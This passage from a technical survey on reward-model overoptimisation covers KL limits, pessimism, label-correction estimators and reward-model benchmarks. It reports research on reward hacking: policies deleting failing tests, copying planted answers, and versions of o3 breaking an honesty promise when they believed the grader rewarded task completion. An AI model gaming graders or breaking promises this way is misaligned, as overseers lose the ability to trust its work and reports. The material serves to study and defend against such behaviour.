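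The law still fitted experiments that broke these assumptions. The gold reward model, a Llama-based model with 70 billion parameters, labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The researchers used these comparisons to train Qwen3 reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and each trained model then chose among up to 8,192 answers to 128 new prompts. The researchers recorded the peak gain in gold reward for each number of comparisons.

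For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The √log M fits explained 97.0% to 99.2% of the variation across model sizes and methods when the labels were error-free, and 94.7% to 96.3% when about a third of the labels were reversed.

These results are strong evidence that returns diminish roughly logarithmically, but weaker evidence for the square root. For the smallest reward model, log M without the root fitted about as well, and slightly better with noisy labels. The experiment increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so it measured the value of labelling new prompts, not of labelling the same ones more thoroughly.

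The test used no human labels and did not train a policy. It compared best-of-N with a reweighting of stored answers that imitates the ideal result of training under a KL penalty. Each peak was found by checking the gold reward, which a designer can't do without collecting some true rewards during optimisation.

### Proxies that are almost right

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy raises its expected value while lowering the expected true reward. Such a proxy would be safe however hard anyone optimised it, but they prove that proxies are almost never unhackable when the agent can choose any policy. Aouad and colleagues note that, apart from trivial cases such as a proxy that gives every policy the same score, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does.

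Suppose patches A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the proxy scores them 1, 0.6 and 0. The proxy ranks the patches perfectly, but it can misrank policies that mix them. A policy that writes A 55% of the time and C otherwise has an expected true reward and an expected score of 0.55. Switching to B every time raises the score to 0.6 and lowers the true reward to 0.5. Both expectations are linear in the policy's probabilities, so if they rank policies differently, some change to those probabilities will always raise one and lower the other.

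This is a strict standard, because a proxy can be hackable and still lead to a good result. In the example, the best policy under the proxy is to write A every time, which is also the best policy under the true reward. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible change of policy, but it doesn't predict how often training makes a harmful change.

A geometric argument by Karwowski and colleagues (2024) helps explain why harm tends to come late in training. Suppose each unit of correctness in code is worth 1 point and each page of comments is worth −0.5, but the proxy scores each page at +0.5. At first, training that follows the proxy's gradient adds half a page of comments for each unit of correctness, so the true reward rises by 0.75. Once the code is as correct as the assistant can make it, only more comments can raise the proxy, and each added page lowers the true reward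 by 0.5.

A very low average error doesn't guarantee a good policy. For example, a reward model might score every code patch correctly except the 1 in 1,000 that delete the failing test. Their true reward is 0, but the model scores them 1.1, slightly above the best honest patch at 1. Its average error is only 0.0011, yet the policy with the highest score deletes the test every time and earns a true reward of 0 instead of 1.

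If the training data gave every possible outcome a probability of at least q, an average error of ε could hide an error of at most ε/q on any one outcome, and the loss would be at most 2ε/q. To guarantee a loss below 0.1 with q = 0.001, the average error would have to be below 0.00005. For a language model, q is practically zero because there are so many possible answers. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that a small enough error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error there are realistic data distributions under which the resulting policy can still have high regret. Similar problems remain when training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

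### What a KL limit can and cannot do

A limit on KL divergence still helps because it restricts how common rare answers can become. If patches that delete tests start at 0.1% of answers, a divergence of 0.1 allows their share to rise to at most about 4%, and a divergence of 0.5 to at most about 13%. But the limit also restricts good answers. By the bound of Aouad and colleagues, a divergence of 0.5 allows a gain of at most one standard deviation in true reward.

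In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the policy's divergence lower but did not raise the gold reward at any given divergence. It did raise the proxy reward, which widened the gap between the two. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, a designer could get the same benefit by checking the true reward periodically and stopping when it peaks.

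A KL penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough. Suppose the error is independent of an answer's quality and exceeds any large value t with probability 1/t². The policy can act normally 99.9% of the time, and otherwise write only answers whose error exceeds a million. Such answers make up one in 10¹² of the starting policy's output, so the divergence is at most

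0.001 × log 10¹² ≈ 0.028.

Their errors average two million, so the average score rises by about 2,000 while the true reward stays the same. Moving further into the tail raises the score without limit, even though the divergence can shrink towards zero. If the errors were instead normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a divergence of 0.028 could add at most 0.24 points of error to the average score.

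Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a weak enough KL penalty lets the true reward rise if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, but that the penalty may not produce any gain if errors are heavy-tailed. They also examined the tails of some existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, so heavy-tailed error is a possibility to check for but does not describe ordinary practice.

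Capping the scores is a fairly simple remedy for heavy tails. If all scores lie within a range of width B, a policy with divergence K can raise its average score by at most B√(K/2), which is 1.2 points for a range of 10 and a divergence of 0.028. Pass-or-fail checks and most rubrics already have a limited range. But a cap only limits the size of an error. The tampering patches in the best-of-N table score just 10, and they still make up most of the output after enough optimisation.

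### Being pessimistic about uncertain answers

Pessimism is meant to lower the score of an answer when there is little evidence behind it. Suppose the reward model estimates that strategy A earns 0.6, give or take 0.05, and strategy B earns 0.7, give or take 0.4. An ordinary learner picks B. A pessimistic one compares the lower ends of the ranges, 0.55 and 0.3, and picks A.

If the ranges are right, the chosen strategy earns at least the lower end of its range, which is at least as high as the lower end of the best strategy's range. The lower end of the best strategy's range is at most two margins of error below that strategy's true reward, so the loss is at most two margins of error. This bound depends on how well the data cover good behaviour, and large uncertainty about other strategies does not increase it. If A is the best strategy, the learner loses at most 0.1, however wide the range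 for B is.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) studied rewards learned from comparisons. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary, they proved that a policy trained on the ordinary best-fitting reward can fail even though the estimate converges, while a policy trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds if the data meet a coverage condition. The proof assumes that rewards are linear in known features. A neural network doesn't provide reliable uncertainty ranges for its reward estimates, so developers have to approximate them.

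The usual approximation is an ensemble of reward models. The designer can use the lowest of their scores, or the average minus a multiple of their spread. In experiments using Gao and colleagues' gold-model set-up, this reduced overoptimisation and improved the resulting policies, even with a quarter of the labels reversed.

However, ensembles miss any mistake that all the members make. *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) reports that ensembles worked better when the members had been pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately, presumably because their mistakes were less alike. The plant-watering robot's 500 reward models would also miss any mistake they all made.

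Pessimism can also be excessive. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compares two ways of preparing for a wrong reward model. Standard robust optimisation picks the policy with the best result under the worst plausible rewards. The paper's alternative picks the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the policy's reward and the best policy's reward under the same reward function.

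Suppose a reward model scores two answers 1 and 0.8, and the errors in the two scores could total as much as 0.5. Standard robust optimisation gives each answer a probability of 50%, despite the first answer's higher score, because favouring either one would lose more if that answer turned out to be overrated. Minimising the worst-case regret instead gives the first answer a probability of 70%. The regret is then at most 0.21, compared with 0.35 for an even split and 0.30 for always choosing the first answer.

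In reinforcement learning, the new method adds a reward bonus for answers that score highly but that the policy rarely gives. Its gold reward peaked at 1.43, against 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. Standard robust optimisation reached only 0.79, so this form of pessimism lowered the reward on balance. These figures are again peak rewards from a gold model, and a designer would have to find the peak to obtain them.

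### Collecting fresh labels

Unlike KL limits and pessimism, fresh labels change the reward model. Labelling outputs selected by optimisation targets the errors that optimisation has made important. In the best-of-N example, 100 randomly chosen patches from the starting policy would include about one that tampers, while 100 patches selected with N = 64 would include about 47. A reviewer who notices the tampering can then correct the score before further optimisation.

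Christiano and colleagues' Pong agents sometimes went wrong when all the comparisons came at the start of training, which also suggests that it helps to keep updating the reward model as the policy trains. Google DeepMind's method for reducing the number of labels needed supports this too, although updating the reward model throughout was only one of its changes.

Fresh labels only help if the reviewers notice the tampering. Otherwise, the new labels add more data that supports the error. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often end up with shared blind spots. An AI judge trained on its predecessor's verdicts seems especially prone to this.

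### Policies that pursue the grader

A policy can exploit errors in the reward estimate without representing the grader, because training reinforces whatever scores well. But a capable language model can also learn to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that directly, which researchers call reward-seeking. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

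Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, test whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They train two copies of the model, each on a different set of synthetic documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, the preferences are swapped. If the copies then behave differently, each favouring what its supposed grader rewards, beliefs about the grader must be influencing the behaviour. Putting the same information in the prompt would work less well, because a model might disbelieve it or recognise a test.

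Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but could complete its coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
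|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to be dishonest. Learning that honesty would be rewarded changed its behaviour.

Milder tests used differences in coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers. As a control, other documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, and those results changed comparatively little during training. This makes it unlikely that later versions just absorbed the documents better. However, the strength of the trend varied between evaluations, and these versions of o3 are not the one that OpenAI released.

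Training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to cheat on tests had a still larger effect, raising the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. A model that learns to exploit one faulty check may therefore become more responsive to graders in general.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 results, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

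The variety of the training tasks may explain this. In the simplest models of reinforcement learning, a trait with frequency p spreads at a rate proportional to p(1 − p) times the difference in average reward between answers with and without it. A trick that works on one kind of task out of 100 contributes to that difference only 1% of the time, while reasoning about the grader can raise reward on every task. *Physics of RL* analyses a toy mathematical model and finds that, with diverse enough training, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

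Teun van der Weij and colleagues develop a more general theory in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework, trait selection decomposition, describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several training pipelines and models. It predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

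That prediction is a problem because varying the training environments is the standard way to remove a learned shortcut. If an agent always finds a coin at the right-hand end of a level, it may learn to run right instead of looking for the coin, and moving the coin during training exposes the mistake. Similar variation doesn't expose reward-seeking, because the grader's judgement determines the reward in every training environment and a policy that predicts it correctly is never penalised. A KL limit or a pessimistic estimate would help little, because both guard against answers that the reward model overrates. A reward-seeking policy may produce no such answers until it works somewhere that nobody is grading, or where it expects the grader to reward something its developers do not want.

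## Correcting a cheap estimate with a few true rewards

A designer with new labels can refit the reward model, or keep it fixed and use the labels to correct its scores. If the labels are the true rewards of randomly chosen outputs, the corrected estimate is right on average, however inaccurate the model's scores are.

### Estimating an average

Say the coding assistant has written 10,000 outage reports, and an AI judge accepts 80% of them. Engineers then check another 200 reports, chosen at random. The judge accepts 82% of these and the engineers accept 72%, so the judge's rate is 10 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from the judge's 80% on the original reports gives an estimate that engineers would accept 70% of them.

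This method is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. If Y is an output's true reward and f is the judge's score, then

E[Y] = E[f] + E[Y − f]

for any judge at all. PPI estimates the first term from the N outputs that only the judge has scored, and the second from the n outputs that people have also checked. The engineers' own average was 0.72. PPI lowers it to 0.70 because the judge scored their sample slightly higher than the rest, which suggests that the sample was a little better than usual.

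The two groups are independent, so the variance of the estimate is

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n.

Suppose the judge wrongly accepted 24 of the 200 checked reports and wrongly rejected 4. The difference Y − f then has a variance of 0.14 − 0.10² = 0.13, and the variance of the estimate is 0.16/10,000 + 0.13/200, or 0.00067. That gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.70 ± 0.05. Without the judge, the engineers would need to label about 300 reports to get the same precision. Using only the judge gives a very precise but wrong estimate of 0.80 ± 0.01.

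### How many labels a judge can save

The variance depends on how much the judge's errors vary, not on their average. A judge that scored every report exactly 0.10 too high would be perfect, because one label would reveal the error. With plenty of verdicts on unlabeled reports, PPI beats the plain average of the labels only if Var(Y − f) is smaller than Var(Y). When the judge's scores vary as much as the true rewards, this requires a correlation above 0.5 between them, and below that the judge adds more noise than it removes.

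A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge a weight λ:

estimate = (average label) + λ × (judge's average on the N outputs − judge's average on the n checked ones).

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the weight with the lowest variance, which is Cov(Y, f)/Var(f) times N/(N + n). For the outage reports, this weight is about 0.73. The estimate becomes 0.705 and is now as precise as one from about 330 labels alone, although it uses only 200. The paper also proves that for pass-or-fail outcomes, no method can be more precise than this version in large samples without further assumptions.

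With the best weight, the judge multiplies the value of each label by

1 / (1 − r²N/(N + n)),

where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true rewards. Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a software library for these methods and report a simulation with 500 labels, 1,000 cheap scores and a correlation of 0.9. The labels were worth about 1,100, as the formula predicts. Unlimited cheap scores would have made them worth over 2,600.

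Real judges can be much less helpful. Merad and colleagues also had a leading language model judge 568 conversations from R-Judge, a safety benchmark labelled by experts. The judge overestimated the share of risky conversations by 13 percentage points, and its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts'. By the formula, 100 expert labels combined with unlimited verdicts from this judge would be only as informative as about 150 labels alone. In repeated trials with 100 labels, the corrected confidence intervals still contained the true rate about as often as they should have, while intervals based on the judge alone did so far less often.

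*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, correction can at most halve the number of true labels needed.

A simple case shows why. Suppose the model succeeds 90% of the time and the judge's yes-or-no verdicts are right 90% of the time. At best, the judge rejects all the failures, which are 10% of outputs, and wrongly rejects another 10%. Accepted outputs are then always good, and rejected ones are good half the time. The variance remaining after the verdict is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with 0.09 without a judge, so the judge reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of 1.8. If the judge's errors were all accepted failures, it would accept everything and save no labels. When the model's success rate and the judge's accuracy are both θ, the best-case factor is 2θ, which cannot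 exceed 2.

The limit does not apply to the judge of the outage reports, because that judge is right 86% of the time and only 72% of the reports are acceptable. The limit matters most for new models that are better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings in practice.

### Modelling the judge's errors

PPI makes no assumptions about how the judge goes wrong. An older method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from medical testing and uses the judge's error rates. If the judge accepts a share a of good reports and a share b of bad ones, it accepts p = aθ + b(1 − θ) of all reports, so

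θ = (p − b)/(a − b).

Among the 200 checked reports, the judge accepted 140 of 144 good ones and 24 of 56 bad ones. With p = 0.80, this gives θ = 0.68. The least reliable input is b, which is estimated from only 56 reports. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has lower variance than this correction in large samples.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, April 2026) takes a different approach. It estimates θ, a and b together by finding the values that make all the observed labels and verdicts most probable, with a and b restricted to plausible ranges. Each range is a 75% credible interval calculated from the labelled data, which for b would be roughly 0.36 to 0.50. The restriction keeps the estimated error rates plausible when labels are scarce, but it biases the estimate if the true value of a or b lies outside its range.

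Some bias can be worth accepting if it lowers the mean squared error. An unbiased estimate with a standard error of 0.030 has a mean squared error of 0.00090, while an estimate with a bias of 0.010 and a standard error of 0.027 has 0.00083, which is 8% lower. Shen and colleagues report reductions of up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all outputs alike. A version that fits separate error rates according to the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. If mean squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, these reductions are equivalent to having about 10% and 43% more labels. The gains were largest when labels were few. However, an unknown bias of one point could change the conclusion for a designer who needs to know whether a new policy is one point better than the old one.

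Error rates measured on one model's outputs can also be wrong for another's. Suppose model A is right 70% of the time, and the judge misjudges 20% of both its right and wrong answers. Model B is right 75% of the time, but its answers are harder to judge, so the judge misjudges 35% of each kind. The judge accepts 62% of A's answers and 57.5% of B's. Correcting both figures with A's error rates gives 70% for A and 62.5% for B, so B appears 7.5 points worse than A although it is 5 points better.

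*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a reversal like this in real data. The study measures a judge's quality by a − b, known as Youden's J, which *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends for choosing judges. On biology questions, one judge's J was 0.38 on answers from a Qwen model and 0.09 on answers from a Gemma model. A comparison that used the same error rates for both models favoured the wrong one with high confidence. The bias grows as 1/J, so sharing error rates is most dangerous with a weak judge. A policy in training is in effect a series of different models, so applying error rates measured on its early answers to its later ones may cause the same kind of error.

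### Correcting rewards during training

Subtracting 0.10 from every score fixes the average but does nothing for training, because the gaps between answers stay the same. Training needs a correction for each answer. The doubly robust return provides one:

R = g + (V/ρ)(Y − g).

Here g is the cheap score and Y is the true reward. V is 1 if someone checks the answer and 0 otherwise, and ρ is the probability of a check. If a lottery decides which answers to check, V averages ρ, so R averages g + (Y − g) = Y. The variance of V/ρ is (1 − ρ)/ρ, which gives

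Var(R) = (1/ρ − 1)(Y − g)².

Suppose a reward model gives a broken patch a score of 0.9, and 5% of patches are checked. If the patch isn't checked, its reward is 0.9. If it is checked, its reward is 0.9 − 20 × 0.9 = −17.1, which exactly cancels the undeserved rewards of 19 unchecked patches like it. The standard deviation of the reward is 3.9, but it would be 0.44 if the score were 0.1. A better reward model therefore makes training steadier, even though the average reward is correct either way.

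Setting g to 0 gives inverse-probability weighting, which assigns 0 to unchecked answers and multiplies the reward of checked ones by 1/ρ. This is also unbiased, but a working patch gets a reward of 20 one time in 20 and 0 otherwise. The name "doubly robust" refers to a broader property, that the average is right if either the checking probabilities or the scores are right. Here the designer sets the checking probabilities, so the average is right even if the scores are wrong. Averaging R over many outputs gives the PPI estimate, apart from chance variation in how many answers are checked.

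Every kind of answer must have some chance of being checked, or the policy can exploit scoring errors in the kinds that nobody checks. The score g must also come from a model fitted to earlier data. If the model is first refitted to the new label Y, the correction Y − g shrinks towards zero. Training can be biased even when the reward is unbiased, because algorithms such as PPO introduce approximations of their own.

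The checking rate can vary between answers. Wang, whose work on audits also uses this return, shows that for a fixed average rate, the variance is lowest when each answer's rate is proportional to the square root of its score's expected squared error. If half the answers have an expected squared error of 0.16 and the other half 0.01, the first half should be checked four times as often. With an average rate of 5%, the rates are 8% and 2%, and partial checking adds 28% less variance than it would if every answer had a 5% rate.

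### A test with a planted exploit

In November 2026, Wang reported a fine-tuning experiment in which a language model could earn proxy reward by copying someone else's answer. The model solved short arithmetic problems, and each prompt included an answer from "a classmate", which was right 30% of the time. Half of the proxy reward came from a simple reward model and half from agreeing with the classmate. A program could check whether an answer was correct, but each check counted as a purchased label.

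Each run trained on 25,600 responses. The table gives results at a 5% checking rate, except for methods that checked nothing or everything.

| Reward used for training | Labels bought during training | Final accuracy | Average accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy only | 0 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Proxy with a tenfold KL penalty | 0 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| True labels mixed in without weighting | 1,242 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
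| Inverse-probability weighting | 1,288 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Doubly robust, with the proxy as g | 1,263 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Doubly robust, with a recalibrated proxy | 1,288 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| True reward for every response | 25,600 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

With the proxy alone, the model learned to copy the classmate almost every time. Using the unweighted true reward in place of the proxy whenever someone had checked an answer did not help. If a fraction ρ of answers is checked, a response with true reward Y gets an average reward of ρY plus (1 − ρ) times its proxy reward. Copying a wrong answer adds 0.5(1 − ρ) to this average, while giving a correct answer that ignores the classmate adds ρ. If the reward model scores both responses equally, copying gets a higher average reward when ρ is below a third. At a checking rate of 20%, accuracy ended at only 0.45.

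The experiment is good evidence that weighting matters, but weaker evidence for the doubly robust return in particular. Inverse-probability weighting, which doesn't use the proxy, reached the same final accuracy. The proxy helped the model learn faster, but fitting its reward model had already taken 4,096 true labels, more than three times as many as the checks during training. The recalibrated version used 5,384 labels in total and had an average accuracy of 0.95 during training. Inverse-probability weighting averaged 0.94 with 5,060 labels, so little of the advantage remains.

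The test was also small. The policy was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and Wang ran each method with three random seeds. The designer had also planted the exploit. In Wang's corridor and grid tasks, training directly on a reward model fitted to the checked outcomes did about as well as using the doubly robust return, but both failed on most of those tasks, so the comparison provides little evidence about which is better.

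A few true labels can also help decide when to stop training. Wang saved nine versions of the policy from each run and tried to pick the best one. The versions chosen by proxy reward had accuracy 0.13 below the best on average. Spreading 64 checks evenly over the versions and applying the doubly robust correction reduced the gap to 0.03. A more elaborate method that concentrated checks on the leading versions did slightly worse.

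A designer who checks repeatedly needs a stricter standard of evidence. If twenty independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Merad and colleagues' library therefore includes confidence sequences, which keep the total chance of error below a chosen level however often the designer checks.

### Why some checking is unavoidable

Even an unlimited number of proxy signals cannot always replace true labels. Wang proves this by comparing two possible worlds in which each policy produces the same proxy signals in both, but success in one world is failure in the other.

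Suppose strategy A repairs 90% of bugs and strategy B repairs 10% in one world, and these rates are swapped in a second world. Unit tests and the AI judge give the same results in both. Any policy's success rates in the two worlds add up to 1, while the best possible rates add up to 1.8. The policy therefore falls short of the best rate by a total of 0.8 across the two worlds, and by at least 0.4 in one of them. A learner that never observes a true label has the same chance of choosing any given policy in both worlds, so in at least one world it has at least a 50% chance of a shortfall of 0.4 or more. In general, if the best policy achieves V* in both worlds, the 0.4 in this bound becomes V* − ½.

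The proof applies only if the reversed world can't be ruled out. A designer who knows that the judge is right more often than wrong can rule it out, but needs some basis for knowing this. In the arithmetic experiment, the bonus for copying was the same whether the classmate was right or wrong, so the designer could not use it to tell whether copying was a good idea.

Related bounds show that keeping the policy close to its starting point reduces the need for true labels but does not remove it. Let σ be the standard deviation of the proxy's error on the starting policy's outputs, and let C be the largest allowed chi-squared divergence from that policy, a measure of change that penalises large increases in probability more heavily than KL divergence does. Following the proxy then loses at most 2σ√C compared with the best policy within the limit. But there are pairs of worlds in which a learner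 that chooses between two policies without true labels loses at least σ√C/(2√2) on average in one of them. With σ = 0.1 and C = 1, these bounds are 0.20 and 0.035.

### When the true labels are wrong

PPI estimates the average label, and the doubly robust return averages to the label. If the labels are wrong, both methods reproduce the mistakes.

Random mistakes do limited harm. If engineers mislabel 10% of reports regardless of quality, an average label of 0.70 means the true share of acceptable reports is (0.70 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.75. Replacing each label with (label − η)/(1 − 2η), where η is the known error rate, makes the labels correct on average. In training, random mistakes shrink every difference between policies by the same factor, so the best policy stays the same and only the noise increases. In one of Wang's simulations, the learner knew that 10% of its verified outcomes were wrong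 and still found the best plan in all 200 worlds.

Systematic labeling mistakes are much worse. If 6% of the outage reports give a convincing but false cause and the engineers accept them, the true share is 0.64, and collecting more labels only narrows the interval around 0.70. In training, the policy would learn to write more of these reports, because they earn full reward on average even when engineers check them.

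The error is especially hard to notice if the judge makes the same mistakes as the people checking it. Y − f is then zero for the reports that need correcting, so the judge looks accurate and the estimate looks precise. This can also happen when a model supplies the labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tests judges on 54 collections of code, but human experts scored only 15 of them, and a model calibrated to those experts labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges this as a weakness, since most of its agreement figures compare a judge with a model's labels.

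A designer who can run some thorough investigations can use them to measure the engineers' error, just as the engineers measured the judge's, and apply the correction a second time. This takes a fair number of investigations. If engineers wrongly accept 6% of reports, the estimate of that error is accurate only to within about 8 percentage points with 30 investigations, and to within about 3 with 300.

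*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) proposes comparing at least three imperfect measurements when nobody can supply reliable labels. In the simplest case, half the outputs are good and each judge errs equally often on good and bad ones. If the judges' errors are independent, the correlation between two judges' verdicts is the product of their correlations with the truth. Suppose the correlation is 0.48 between the first and second judges, 0.32 between the first and third, and 0.24 between the second and third. The first judge's squared correlation with the truth is 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, so its correlation is 0.8 and it is right 90% of the time.

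The square root could also be −0.8, and choosing the positive value assumes that the judge is better than chance. The assumption that the judges err independently is harder to justify. If all three accept the same false reports, their agreement makes each of them look more accurate. Egami and Shin relax this assumption by letting errors depend on observed features of the text, such as its difficulty, and with more than three judges the data can partly test it. But the AI judges of computer-use agents mostly failed on the same attempts, and adding judges that make the same errors would not reveal the problem.

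## How reward models are tested

A few true rewards can correct an average score, but they don't show which of two reward models will train the better coding assistant. To compare the models, a designer can count how often each one agrees with preferences left out of its training data, measure the distance between its rewards and the true ones, or train a policy on it and test the patches the policy writes. Training a policy is the most direct test, but it requires a separate run for each reward model, and a bad result may come from the training algorithm instead. Most developers therefore start by measuring agreement with the held-out preferences.

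### Ranking accuracy

Ranking accuracy is the share of test cases in which the reward model gives the preferred answer the highest score. It requires only preference labels, so nobody has to know the true reward of any answer.

*RewardBench 2* contains 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% are requests that people sent to chatbots and that had not appeared in earlier tests, so a reward model is less likely to have trained on them. For most prompts, the model scores four answers, only one of which is good, so guessing would pick the good one 25% of the time.

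The method for deciding which answer is good depends on the domain. A program checks whether an answer follows precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter u. Two language models must agree on whether a factual answer is accurate. For mathematics, a person verifies the answer chosen by majority vote. In another domain, a language model slightly alters each prompt and answers the altered version, which produces fluent responses that don't properly answer the original prompt.

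The exception to the one-good-answer format is a set of 102 prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", that have several right answers. The score on these prompts depends on whether the reward model rates every right answer above every wrong one, and on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right answers. A reward model that strongly prefers "red" to "green" would teach a policy to stop saying "green", even though both answers are right.

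Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. Some of that drop comes from the format, because the first benchmark used pairs of answers and the second mostly uses sets of four. A model that won 90% of independent comparisons would rank the good answer above all three others only 73% of the time. The overall score is a plain average across domains, so it can also hide a weak one. The best model listed scored 84.1 overall but 66.3 on following precise instructions.

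### From test scores to trained policies

Reward models with higher accuracy on *RewardBench 2* tend to choose better answers in best-of-N sampling. The paper compared the benchmark scores of 113 reward models with the quality of their choices among 16 answers to each prompt from seven other tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation was 0.87.

The link between benchmark scores and reinforcement learning results was much weaker. The team used PPO to train Ai2's Tulu 3 policy against 17 reward models. The policy scored 54.1 on a set of nine tests before this training. Poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the policy's score to about 60.

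Some reward models scored well on the benchmark but gave poor results when used to train a policy. This happened when the reward model and the policy started from different models, even closely related ones. For example, a reward model built on Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct was a poor match for the Tulu policy, although both descend from the same Llama base model. Results were also worse when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts. *RewardBench 2* therefore advises developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own policy instead of downloading the model. The experiments don't establish why these mismatches matter.

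In an earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) found that among nine top reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse policies. They had each of these well-known models label 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, then trained a copy of Llama 3.1 on each set of labels with DPO. They put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which. Four of the nine policies did no better than the Llama model they started from.

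Accuracy on a new set of human preferences predicted the votes better. The best predictor was a reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories, with a correlation of 0.80, perhaps because a policy can exploit any domain where the reward model is weak. But with nine data points, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.3 to 0.96, and the researchers compared many metrics before finding this one. They also tested only one starting policy and one training method.

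*RewardBench 2* uses mostly new prompts. Scores on the two versions agreed less for outside models than for models the benchmark's team had trained itself, which suggests that developers had tuned their models to the first version. Scores on the new version correlate strongly with best-of-N performance, which is an improvement, but results from 2026 still show only weak correlations with performance after reinforcement learning.

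### Distances between reward functions

A policy can behave well even if it was trained on a bad reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A and appears aligned, but if A becomes unavailable, it goes to C, the user's least preferred option.

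They proposed comparing the reward functions themselves. Subtracting one from the other won't do, because potential-based shaping and rescaling can change every reward without changing the best policy. Their distance, EPIC, first removes shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn at random. If a designer has added a potential Φ, the first term in the brackets cancels Φ(s′), the next cancels Φ(s), and the last removes the averages that remain. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of steps, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Equivalent rewards are at distance 0, unrelated ones at 0.71 and opposite ones at 1.

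Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a task in which a simulated point must get around a wall. A policy trained on the true reward had a return of −5.2.

| Reward function | Distance, steps from random actions | Distance, steps from an expert | Distance, steps from both | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
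| Inferred from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Learned rewards with a small distance yielded good policies, even after the researchers moved the wall. The reward inferred from demonstrations shows how a policy test can miss a flawed reward. The policy trained alongside it reached −5.4, so anyone judging the reward by that policy would have approved it, but a new policy trained from scratch on the same reward failed.

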